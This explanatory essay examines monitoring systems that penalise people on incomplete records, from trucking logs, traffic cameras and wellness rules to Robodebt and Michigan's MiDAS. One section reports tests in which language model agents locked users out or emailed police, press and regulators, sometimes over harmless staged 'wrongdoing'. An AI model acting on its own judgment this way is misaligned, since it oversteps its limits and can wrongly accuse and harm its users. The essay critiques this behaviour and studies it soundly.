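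Violations of the hours rules dropped sharply. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators, who run a single truck. The rate fell to 8.0% during light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement, according to the researchers' article in MH&L News, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* It then levelled off, perhaps because inspections are rare enough for some drivers to take the risk.

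Other kinds of violation increased. The researchers compared weekly averages for January to early September in 2017 and 2018:

| Type of carrier | Unsafe driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One truck | Up 43.4% | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Up 18.6% | Up by a similar amount |
| Large carriers with their own fleets | Up 6.5% | Slightly down, not significant |

Unsafe driving here includes speeding, frequent lane changes and following too closely. These are raw counts, so they may reflect changes unrelated to the mandate. The published estimate for single-truck carriers is smaller, with 26% more unsafe driving violations and 43% fewer hours violations.

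The crash figures need more caution. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals* gives a weekly average of 1,717 truck crashes before the mandate, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. Light enforcement ran from mid-December to the end of March, so winter weather could explain much of the rise. Comparing the same months in two years avoids that problem, but 2018 might also have been busier. After allowing for freight volumes and the number of registered carriers, Scott and colleagues concluded only that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to those of large carriers, and may have risen. Elking (2022), also using difference-in-differences, found that the mandate did not reduce road deaths.

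Fewer tired drivers may not mean fewer crashes. The University of Arkansas summary cites research in which fatigue has a fairly limited link with fatal truck crashes and unsafe driving has a much stronger one. The researchers' working paper, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019), gives another reason. Drivers who crash while over the legal limit on driving hours face serious legal liability, so they have a reason to be extra careful during those hours. If that is right, some drivers who broke the hours rules partly offset the added risk by driving more carefully, which logbooks did not record.

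### The argument over speeding

Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding but not the crash results. He told the trucking magazine CCJ that he had compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after, and had found "a very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry. He credited telematics, which carriers often buy along with a logging device and which can report a truck's speed to the office.

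Scott gave a partial answer in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, saying that speeding tickets "went up for the smaller guys". Both men could be right. Suppose small carriers account for 20 of every 100 speeding violations. If their violations rise by 30%, to 26, and everyone else's fall by 25%, from 80 to 60, the industry's total falls from 100 to 86.

This doesn't fully reconcile the two accounts, though. Large carriers' unsafe driving violations also rose slightly in the researchers' counts, and according to Supply Chain Dive their working paper reported more speeding in fleets of every size once enforcement became strict. The choice of dates probably matters, because Bryan's "before" period included more than three months when the mandate was already in force. Any speeding it caused from December onwards would have raised his starting point. His two periods also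 covered different seasons.

Bryan's explanation is still plausible and fits the researchers' theory quite well. A driver at a large firm may slow down when a manager can see the truck's speed, but an owner-operator has no manager.

Critics also questioned the measurements. Overdrive's *Post-ELD mandate crash data a knock on hours regs, too* (2019) reports that the researchers did not directly account for miles driven. Scott replied that comparing carriers of different sizes controls for much of this, which is true if small and large carriers' mileage grew at similar rates. Other critics wanted a count of fatigue-related crashes. In Lockridge's *ELD Mandate* (2022), Balthrop answered that such crashes are hard to identify, and that a driver whose dashboard device shows 20 minutes left has a strong reason to rush.

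Inspectors' behaviour may have changed too. FreightWaves' *DOT* describes a report to Congress in which the Department of Transportation noted that electronic logs take officials less time to review and free them for other work. If inspectors spent that time looking for bad driving, recorded violations would rise even if drivers behaved as before. Comparing small carriers with large ones may not remove this effect, because large carriers' logs were already electronic and most of the time saved would come from inspecting small carriers.

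The department acknowledged that it could not isolate the mandate's effect on safety. New hours rules in 2020, exemptions during the pandemic and a new database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations had all arrived within a few years. There is therefore real but uncertain evidence that unsafe driving rose among small carriers, and fairly good reason to doubt that the mandate delivered the expected safety gains.

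### Houston's cameras and the vote to remove them

Houston is a cleaner test because voters ended the monitoring. The city installed red-light cameras at 66 junctions in 2006 and 2007 and issued about 800,000 fines of $75. In November 2010, residents voted by 53% to 47% to ban the cameras, although the police department and the mayor's office wanted to keep them. The city shut them off at once.

Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, used police records from 2003 to 2014 to study what happened next. They concentrated on the removal of Houston's cameras because studying the installation would have been misleading. Houston seems to have chosen junctions that had unusually many crashes in 2003, and crashes at such junctions tend to fall anyway. In San Antonio, which never had cameras, the most dangerous junctions of 2003 had about 50% fewer crashes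 by 2010, a drop similar to that at Houston's camera junctions.

The model starts with a driver approaching a light that has just turned yellow. Driving on saves time but risks a fine and a collision with crossing traffic. Stopping suddenly avoids the fine but risks a collision from behind. A fine is unlikely when a police officer has to witness the offence, but almost certain with a camera. Some drivers will therefore accept a greater risk of being hit from behind, as long as the expected cost of that risk is below the expected fine.

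The model predicts fewer right-angle crashes and more crashes of other kinds while the cameras are on. The safety gain may be small because most drivers who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the cross-traffic has started to move.

After the cameras went off, the changes at Houston's camera junctions relative to other junctions were:

| Comparison group | Angle crashes | Other crashes | All crashes |
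|---|---|---|---|
| Similar Houston junctions without cameras | Up 26% | Down 18% | Down 3% |
| Dallas junctions that kept their cameras | Almost no change | Down 28% | Down 17% |
| Houston junctions matched on crashes before the cameras arrived | Up 10% | Down 9% | Down 3% |

None of the changes in total crashes is statistically significant. The estimates in the first row, which Gallagher and Fisher prefer, show how the mix of crashes can change a lot while the total barely changes. About 32 of every 100 crashes at Houston junctions are angle crashes. A 26% rise in angle crashes adds about 8, and an 18% fall in the other 68 crashes removes about 12, so the total falls by about 4.

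The other rows make the result less certain. The change in the mix is smaller and no longer significant in the third row, and the comparison with Dallas gives no sign that the cameras had prevented angle crashes. In all three comparisons, removing the cameras did not lead to a detectable rise in the total.

Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence that the cameras had reduced injuries, although an angle crash at a junction is about twice as likely as another crash to cause an incapacitating injury. After the cameras' removal, injury crashes fell by about 30% relative to similar Houston junctions, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and hardly changed relative to Dallas. Their 2020 journal version kept the same conclusion.

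Drivers may also have avoided the camera junctions while the cameras were on. Estimates of the rise in traffic there after the vote range from 0% to 18%, but none is statistically significant. If drivers did come back, the extra traffic would have caused some of the later crashes, and the study would make the cameras look better than they were.

The study doesn't prove that the cameras were harmful. Serious injuries are rare and vary a lot from year to year, and at the optimistic end of the margin of error, the programme would have been worth its cost.

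### Cameras that detect more

Cheng and colleagues were able to compare narrow and wide monitoring in a southern Chinese city of about 13 million people, which was installing two kinds of camera at its junctions between 2014 and 2016. The older kind detected only red-light running and wrong-way driving. The newer kind applied machine learning to continuous video and could detect about thirty types of violation, including speeding and driving in the wrong lane. Drivers caught by either kind received a text message about the fine.

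The study compared junctions that received a camera during those years with junctions that received one later, using police reports of 51,364 accidents within 100 metres of a junction. Accidents fell by about 8.3% near the newer cameras and stayed lower. (This figure is approximate because the formula used is inexact when accidents are rare, and an average junction had fewer than one every two months.) The older cameras reduced accidents of the two types they could detect by about 5%, but had no significant effect on the total.

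Cheng and colleagues then checked whether the risk had moved elsewhere. They found no significant change in accidents 100 to 300 metres away, no increase in rear-end collisions and no sign that drivers had become more dangerous to pedestrians or cyclists. Accidents also fell at junctions with an older camera after a newer one appeared nearby, perhaps because drivers couldn't easily tell the two apart.

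The main weakness is that the city chose where to put the cameras. Junctions that received the newer kind already had more accidents, so some of the improvement could be the kind of natural recovery seen in San Antonio. Cheng and colleagues offer decent evidence against this. Accident trends were similar before installation, past accidents did not predict which junctions received cameras, and police officials told them that the city planned locations long in advance. Their search for displaced risk also covers a small area, so it would miss a driver who lost two minutes obeying the lights and made up the time on a motorway several miles away.

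### Does wider observation cure the problem?

The Chinese results suggest that detecting a wider range of violations can help. In the two-task model, this is because people can be penalised for neglecting conduct once the system records it. But Houston and the Chinese city differ in many ways besides their cameras, so we can't attribute the difference between the two studies to the range of violations alone. The comparison within the Chinese city is better evidence, although it shows that wider detection prevented more accidents, not that narrow detection had caused any.

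Accidents that the police attributed to drunk driving or driving without a licence did not change significantly near either kind of camera, because neither could detect these offences. The newer cameras were not designed to detect texting or unworn seat belts but could film them, and accidents linked to these offences fell by roughly 5%.

Recording truckers' speed as well as their hours might stop some of them from rushing, as Bryan believes, but it would not remove their reason to rush. Large carriers can leave spare trailers at a customer's site, while a small carrier's driver often has to wait for loading. The log records those hours but does not make the warehouse any faster. If both hours and speed were recorded, a driver short of time might skimp on something else, such as checking the truck before setting off, though nobody has shown that this happens.

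Scott has suggested more flexible hours instead, which would reduce the pressure directly. The trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, is now testing this idea in two pilot programmes, which will study whether giving drivers more control over their schedules makes them safer (*Supporting America's Truck Drivers*, 2026). The agency has also withdrawn a proposal for devices that would cap the speed of heavy vehicles, on the grounds that trucks slower than the surrounding traffic are a hazard. Balthrop raised a similar worry in 2022, about car drivers losing patience behind two trucks stuck at 62 miles per hour.

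An agency can also ask people for missing context, but the answers may come mainly from those with the staff to provide them. FMCSA lets carriers submit evidence that a crash was not preventable, and excludes the crash from their safety scores if they succeed. Lockridge reports that single-truck carriers disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes, or 0.1%, in the records that Scott and Balthrop examined. Carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291, or 9.2%, and won more often. Counting only at-fault crashes made large firms look 25% safer relative to independent drivers, but did not improve predictions of future crashes. The evidence was accurate, as far as anyone knows, but it was missing for nearly all the small carriers.

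### Fooling the monitor

*'Data Driven' Review*, a review of the sociologist Karen Levy's book on trucking, describes drivers, employers and customers getting round the rules limiting truckers' hours since the 1930s whenever the rules cost them money. Electronic logs made this harder but didn't end it. *ELD Violations Are Down, But Drivers Still Making Simple Mistakes* (Beach, 2019) reported that the regulator had seen hours violations fall but no matching fall in false logs.

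False-log violations then rose fairly steadily from summer 2018 to spring 2020, according to Transport Topics. An official quoted there thought inspectors were probably catching false logs they would have missed on paper. The rise could mean more cheating, better detection or both, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Firms can also avoid the devices legally by running trucks from before the 2000 model year, which are exempt under a rule FMCSA has affirmed. The University of Arkansas summary raises the possibility that some firms run old trucks for this reason, but does not estimate how many.

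Fitness trackers and phone apps are easier to fool. Online shops sell small motorised cradles that rock a phone or tracker so that it counts steps while its owner sits. A driver monitored by a phone app can leave the phone at home, or mark the worst trip of the week as one taken as a passenger.

There is little good evidence on how often people do these things. Cradles are on sale, so somebody presumably buys them, but that doesn't show that many people use them to collect a reward. An insurer could look for missing trips by comparing the car's odometer with the miles in the app, although a gap might also come from a flat battery or another family member using the car. False passenger claims are even harder to identify. An insurer might suspect a customer who claims to have been a passenger only on trips with bad scores, but an honest customer could show the same pattern, having little reason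 to correct a trip that didn't harm their score.

### From a group to one driver

The trucking study counts violations by size of carrier and does not follow individual drivers, so it can't show that the drivers who stopped breaking the hours rules are the ones who started speeding. Some owner-operators may have started following the hours rules because of the new log and driven as carefully as before, while others who had always followed the rules may have begun to speed for unrelated reasons.

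Even if the published estimate is exactly right, it says little about a particular ticket. For every 100 unsafe driving violations that single-truck carriers would have committed anyway, there were 126 after the mandate. The extra 26 make up about 21% of the total. So if an owner-operator blamed a speeding ticket on the mandate, and nothing else were known about the case, the claim would have about a one in five chance of being true. (The chance would be higher if the mandate also made some other drivers more careful, since more than 26 of the 126 would then be new.)

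The same reasoning applies to the Houston figures. If other crashes fell by 18% when the cameras went off, then about 18% of those that happened while the cameras were on would not have happened without them. The police reports can't show which ones, because a crash caused by a driver stopping suddenly to avoid a fine looks much like one caused by a sudden stop for another reason.

The Chinese study counts accidents by junction and month, so the 8.3% fall it found can't show whether any one driver became more careful. Some drivers may have slowed down, some may have taken other roads, and some may not have noticed the camera.

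A red-light camera's photograph can establish that a particular car crossed on red. But Houston sent its fines to the car's registered owner, who may not have been driving, and a photograph of a car may not show how closely a truck was following it when the light changed.

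## Case histories of automated sanctions on incomplete records

Organisations that penalise individuals based on group patterns rarely have to explain themselves, but the governments of Australia and Michigan had to. Inquiries, auditors and courts worked out what each system recorded, what officials concluded from those records and what they left out.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings that often. The tax office separately recorded what employers had paid them, usually as a total for the year.

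The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how an automated system issued debts to people who had received benefits. The system spread the income in a person's tax record equally over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures implied an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a set date. If no reply explained the difference, the system treated the equal amounts as the true ones, recalculated the benefit and issued a debt. The government then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

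An invented example with simplified benefit rules shows what can go wrong. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then stops work to study and claims A$500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight.

- Income in the tax record: 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000
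- Income assumed for each fortnight: 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000
- Assumed overpayment per fortnight: 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$300
- Debt: 13 × 300 = A$3,900

She owes nothing. But suppose another student claimed the same benefit for the same months, earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid the income. He does owe A$3,900, and his tax record also shows A$26,000. The two students have the same yearly total, but a few payslips would show which of them owes money.

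Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to concede in 2019, was in much the same position as the woman in the example. She told the public inquiry that she had worked full-time for six months and then stopped working to study, and that the system had averaged her pay over the whole year.

Averaging does little harm when incomes are steady, but Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the inquiry, reported on the blog Austaxpolicy that hardly any recipients had a steady income. Among recipients with income, the share whose income was stable over the year was under 3% for youth payments, about 5% for the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of the people with variable incomes had periods when their income was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their own average.

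Recipients had to supply the missing payslips themselves. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, quotes the criticism that the system effectively shifted the onus of proof from the welfare agency to them. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. Many people struggled to find payslips, bank statements or former employers from years earlier.

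The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the inquiry's finding that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. By the end of May 2017, about 29 tribunal decisions had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The government neither followed nor appealed these decisions, so the question didn't reach a court until 2019.

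In all, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised refunds, and in November 2020 it agreed to pay a further A$112 million. The judge who approved that settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume they had blundered. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then uncovered thousands of new documents, and claimants alleged that officials had known the scheme was illegal or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled this claim too, so no court decided whether it was true.

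About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million under the 2026 Robodebt settlement. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

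However, when officials later recalculated the unlawful averaged debts from better evidence, they found that some people owed at least as much as the government had collected. Roughly 202,000 others in the class action had debts based largely on payslips and bank statements they had supplied themselves. The mismatches were sometimes a good reason to ask people for an explanation, but it was a mistake to treat the lack of an answer as proof of a debt.

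### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with harsher consequences, because its system accused people of fraud. The agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 and let it decide fraud cases automatically until August 2015.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how MiDAS worked. When the wages employers had paid didn't match a claim for benefits, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen online letters and 14 if they received paper ones. The agency's rules treated a missing reply as deliberate fraud, but the new version of the questionnaire no longer warned people of this.

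Claimants who replied could still receive a fraud finding, because some of the multiple-choice answers triggered one even if the claimant also said the error was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, although these rules defined fraud as an intentional false statement or concealment.

The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices didn't explain that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. If claimants neither appealed nor paid, the agency seized their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

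Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she says she didn't see. A year later the agency billed her for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that, because she was no longer claiming benefits, she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left letters in her account unread. The agency reconsidered her case in 2017.

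The agency sent its questionnaire and notices to an address that another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, had already left. It took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. She later signed a court agreement admitting fraud and committing her to pay $6,793.70, so her case is ambiguous. It does show how an agency can correctly find that someone misreported wages and then conclude, without testing it, that the person was dishonest.

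MiDAS also averaged. A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended that the agency spread a claimant's earnings evenly when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The employer's silence therefore counted against the claimant. (CSG also advised that an examiner should review the system's recommendations, which would have been a real safeguard if the examiner had asked for weekly wages.)

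The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports on cases that the computer had identified and staff had then handled. The agency overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454 cases it re-examined. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of these reversals, and new information from the claimant accounted for another 15%. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get.

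Several error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Fraud findings counted | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|
| Findings that went before judges, in a 2016 state audit (FOX 17) | 92% |
| Some of the 53,633 automated cases, in an early state review (Michigan Public) | 93% |
| 40,195 findings made by computer and never appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency) | 85% |
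| 22,589 findings with staff involvement and never appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency) | 44% |

Local station FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) counts every outcome except a judge upholding the agency, including cases that judges modified or sent back. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covers the first batch of cases the state re-examined. The last two rows come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers the completed review.

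Human judgement may explain some of the gap between 85% and 44%, but staff applied the same rules as the computer, and the cases that went to them may have been stronger to begin with. Even with staff involved, the agency dropped 44% of findings.

The completed review also found that in most of the reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. So MiDAS had often identified real overpayments but wrongly penalized them as fraud. The agency expected to refund more than $20.8 million.

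The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement of the class action after seven years of litigation. The state's Supreme Court had limited the class to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, which left about 3,000 plaintiffs (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Michigan has since banned fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

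### Workers and students

Private organisations don't usually have to disclose their records in this way, so there is less evidence about them. In 2021 delivery drivers in several American states told the news site Motherboard that Amazon's in-van camera system recorded them as following too closely when another car cut in front of them, and as distracted when they checked a side mirror. These events lowered the scores that helped decide their bonuses.

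Amazon replied that accidents had fallen by 48% in a pilot of the cameras. Both accounts could be true, since the cameras can make drivers safer on average and still penalize a careful driver for another driver's lane change. The road-facing camera had presumably filmed the other car, so the missing fact was available.

In identity checks, the missing fact may be outside the system. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, lost access to the Uber Eats app in 2021 after its software repeatedly failed to match his selfies with his photograph. The company treated the mismatches as a sign that someone else was using his account. Manjang could not have corrected the error by taking another selfie, because the same software would have checked it. He brought a discrimination claim with the support of Britain's equality regulator, and Uber settled it in 2024.

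In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees in Kraków had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that this review was little more than symbolic. This mattered because European data law restricts decisions made without real human involvement. The drivers had not had a chance to put their side to the reviewers. The court ruled on the process and did not decide whether each driver had committed fraud, so we can't tell from the case how often Uber's fraud software was wrong.

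Students have had a similar experience with software that estimates whether a machine wrote an essay. In October 2025 Australia's ABC reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating. It said the reported figures were substantially overstated. It had stopped using its AI detector in March 2025, before the report.

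A detector analyses only the finished text, not the drafts, notes or hours in the library behind it. Staff asked some students for handwritten notes and their internet search histories. A student who kept no drafts is in the same position as a welfare recipient who threw away old payslips, as neither had reason to think they would need them.

### Language models that act on what they read

Language models, the software behind chatbots, raise a related problem when companies let them send emails or run commands, because a model can act immediately on its interpretation of a set of documents.

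In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Opus 4, describing the tests it had run before release. In some of these tests, the model had access to a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and instructions that encouraged it to take initiative. It often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and the police. In one scenario, it was working for a fictional drug company, found signs of falsified trial data and wrote to American regulators.

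These were tests, so no real person lost access to anything, and ordinary users don't usually combine such tools and instructions. Anthropic thought this kind of intervention might be right in principle, but warned that the model could intervene wrongly if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. It advised caution about prompts that invite bold action.

The warning makes sense because an agent of this kind may read only part of the record. A folder of company files might contain an alarming spreadsheet but not the phone call in which a manager reported it, or the lawyer's advice that followed. An employee who found the same spreadsheet could ask a colleague about it, but a model needs to have been given a way to ask, and has to use it.

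*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), by Agrawal and colleagues, later tested models from several developers in staged cases of misconduct. Rates of reporting to outsiders varied widely between model families. They rose substantially when the instructions urged the model to act morally, and fell when it had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. Whether the same evidence led to a report therefore depended on how the agent was set up, which is a poor basis for an accusation.

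In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI model to test others. In some of its scenarios, the supposed wrongdoing was harmless by design, such as a company dumping clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. Some models still tried to report it. Anthropic suspected that they were responding more to a familiar story pattern than to any harm, and considered current models unready to make such reports on their own.

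MiDAS applied fixed rules that ignored intent. A language model can consider intent and excuses, but it may fill gaps in the record with the most likely story. Someone appealing a MiDAS decision could at least point to the rule that was wrong.

### What a missing reply is worth

In the two government schemes, officials had weak evidence and counted a lack of reply as further evidence. This raises the question of how much a lack of reply can add.

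Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 were overpaid and 700 weren't. If 60% of each group fail to reply, because they have moved house or don't understand the letter, then 600 people don't reply and 180 of them were overpaid. That is 30%, the same share as among everyone flagged, so failing to reply is not evidence of overpayment here.

Now suppose that people who were correctly paid are only half as likely to stay silent, because they want to clear their names. Then 210 of them don't reply, alongside the same 180 who were overpaid, and the share of silent people who owe money rises to 46%. Silence is now some evidence of a debt, but a system that bills everyone who didn't reply still bills more people who owe nothing than people who owe money.

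Both governments could have learned what a missing reply indicated by tracing a few hundred people who had not replied and checking their payslips. Officials had little reason to do so under either scheme, because checking costs money and each person who did not reply was recorded as a debt. The savings forecast for Robodebt depended on those debts.

People with a steady address and organised files were better able to prove their case in time, an advantage that had little to do with honesty. The Federal Court of Australia noted in 2021 that many welfare recipients are poorly equipped to challenge a debt, and that the government had far more resources and information than they did. The small trucking firms that contested hardly any of their crashes were in a similar position.

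### Why scandals don't reveal the error rate

Robodebt and MiDAS became public because they went badly wrong for so many people. A system that wrongly penalised one person in 200, or made frequent mistakes too small to be worth a lawyer's time, would probably never prompt a royal commission. The 85% from Michigan is therefore not a reliable estimate for an insurer's app or a delivery firm's camera, but the lack of a scandal doesn't show that those systems are accurate either.

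Appeals are a doubtful guide to the error rate, even within one system. Of the Michigan fraud findings from this period, 4,955 ended through an appeal and 62,784 were never appealed, so about 7% went to appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make appeals overstate the error rate. Consistent with this, the agency overturned only about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed, compared with the 92% that failed before judges in the audit.

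Selection may not explain all of that gap. The Michigan agency pointed out that hearings often reveal facts it didn't have. A review of old files will miss some of those facts, so the 70% could be too low.

The number of people in a class action is an even worse measure of how many were wrongly penalised. Michigan's settlement covered only 3,000 people, mostly because of a deadline for bringing claims, while the agency reversed about 44,000 findings. In Australia, the number of registered claimants depends partly on how many people heard about the settlement and felt able to do the paperwork.

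Reversed cases also include both people who did nothing wrong and people whose fault the agency couldn't prove. When Michigan dropped a finding because an employer wouldn't supply weekly wages, it still didn't know whether the claimant had been working. Neither country's inquiry set out to count people who had cheated but were never flagged, so the cases can't show whether a more careful system would have caught fewer cheaters.

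Language models are easier to measure in one respect, because the tester writes the scenario, knows whether the accusation is true, and can run the test a thousand times. A developer could report how often a model accuses the innocent party when the exonerating email is missing from the folder, and how often it looks for that email before making an accusation. But the result would depend on the scenarios chosen, and a scenario about clean water in the sea does not represent common workplace disputes.

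## What the law requires before a score may cost someone money or work

Michigan's claimants had 30 days to appeal, and Australia's welfare recipients had to find their own old payslips. In both schemes, facts missing from the record counted only if the accused person supplied them in time. Laws on wellness programmes, driving scores and platform work provide other ways to account for missing facts. These laws differ mainly in how a person can add those facts and who has to do the work.

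### Another way to earn the reward

American law generally forbids an employer's health plan to charge people more because of their health, with an exception for wellness programmes that meet certain conditions. The current rules are in *FAQs about Affordable Care Act and Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (2026), from the Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury. A programme that simply rewards people for taking part, as the one in the Illinois trial did, must be open to all similarly situated employees, but it doesn't have to offer anyone a second way to earn the money.

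The rules are stricter if the reward depends on a health factor. An outcome-based programme requires a result, such as not smoking or reaching a certain blood pressure. If someone misses the target, whatever the reason, the plan must either waive it or offer a "reasonable alternative standard", which is another way to earn the same reward. The employer may not ask for a doctor's note first, according to WELCOA's *Quick Guide to Incentive Rules* (2019), from an American wellness industry body.

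An activity-only programme, such as a walking scheme, can be less generous. According to HR Policy Association's *Final Rule on Wellness Programs*, the employer may offer another way to earn the reward only to people for whom the activity is medically inadvisable, or unreasonably difficult because of a medical condition, and may ask for proof. A wheelchair user could therefore claim another way to earn a walking reward, but a healthy swimmer who rarely walks probably could not.

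Rewards and penalties tied to health can reach 30% of the total cost of employee-only cover, or 50% for programmes aimed at tobacco. If that cover costs $9,000 a year, the limits are $2,700 and $4,500.

The reasonable alternative avoids a difficult problem of measurement. If an employee gains weight while giving up smoking and so misses a weight target, her employer doesn't have to find out that she has stopped smoking or decide how far that makes up for the weight. She can earn the full reward by, for example, taking a nutrition course. But the course takes time, even for people whose health was fine all along, and anyone who doesn't finish it still loses the reward.

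The plan must state in its notices that the alternative exists, whom to contact about it, and that the plan will accommodate the recommendations of a person's own doctor.

### Refunds for months already charged

Many employers add a surcharge to the premiums of tobacco users. At the retailer Target it was about $800 a year, according to *Target Corp.’s Tobacco Surcharge Win Highlights Limits of DOL Guidance*, a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods. Employees could avoid it by being tobacco-free, quitting for six months or completing the company's programme for giving up tobacco. Courts are now considering what happens when an employee completes such a programme partway through the year.

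The statute requires the "full reward" to be available but doesn't specify whether this covers the whole year or only the months that remain. The departments favoured the whole year in the preamble, the explanation published with their 2013 rules. In its example, an employee who satisfies the alternative on 1 April must also receive the discount for January, February and March. On an $800 surcharge, that would be a refund of $200. The rules themselves don't include this passage.

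With a refund, the incentive to complete the programme is $800 whether the employee finishes in February or November, but without one, finishing at the end of November saves only about $67. Without a refund, an employee who hears about the programme late pays most of the penalty despite having done what the plan asked, though employers could argue that this rewards people for acting quickly.

Employees had filed more than 80 lawsuits over these surcharges by the summer of 2026, over 30 of them since January, according to the law firm Groom Law Group. They rely on ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. Most argue that the employer should have offered refunds or described the alternative more fully. In July, federal courts ruled wholly or mostly for three employers:

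| | Target | Campbell Soup | United Surgical Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of earlier charges | Both sides assumed the law requires it, and the court accepted that Target's plan provides it | Not required | Not required |
| Notices | No need to mention the employee's doctor | No need to mention the employee's doctor | Claim continues, because the main plan summary did not describe the programme's terms |
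| Result | Case dismissed | Case dismissed | Refund claim dismissed |

Target's victory was narrow. The company argued that its surcharge was a single annual charge that fell to zero once an employee qualified for the exemption. The plan gives Target discretion to interpret its terms, and the court found this reading reasonable. Under this reading, an employee who completes Target's programme mid-year should get the earlier payments back.

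The Campbell ruling is a bigger setback for employees. *Seeing Through the Smoke* (Camp, Wozniak and Perkowski, 2026) explains that the court took "full" to guarantee a reward of the same size. On this reading, an employer can't waive only half the surcharge for people who take the course, but it doesn't have to refund past payments. The court also held that the plaintiff lacked standing (the right to bring the case). He had paid the surcharge but never enrolled in the course, and he didn't claim that a refund would have persuaded him to.

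Nearly all the plaintiffs in these cases are in a similar position, according to Groom Law Group, so it is hard to tell how many people the lack of refunds has hurt. Some may have ignored a good alternative, while others may never have noticed it in the plan documents. The lawsuits don't show who belongs to which group, because few plaintiffs describe trying to use the alternative.

The Target and Campbell courts also declined to enforce the requirement to mention the employee's doctor. They relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes independently instead of deferring to a government agency. The statute requires notice of the alternative and of any waiver but doesn't mention doctors. If other courts agree, employees will still be entitled to the alternative but may be less likely to learn that medical advice can change it.

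### Who is winning, and the new guidance

Employers haven't clearly won most of the 2026 rulings on tobacco surcharges. *Employer favorable trend emerges from tobacco cessation class actions* (Nixon Peabody, 2026), published by the law firm in early April, described courts as increasingly rejecting the suits. A week later, *Plaintiffs Still Mostly Prevail At Dismissal In Tobacco Surcharge Cases* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that one case had been dismissed in the previous month while four had survived, wholly or in part. Both could be right if employees had been winning even more often before. A defence lawyer quoted in a Bloomberg article (reproduced by Wagner Law Group, 2026) called the trend "more mixed", which seems fair.

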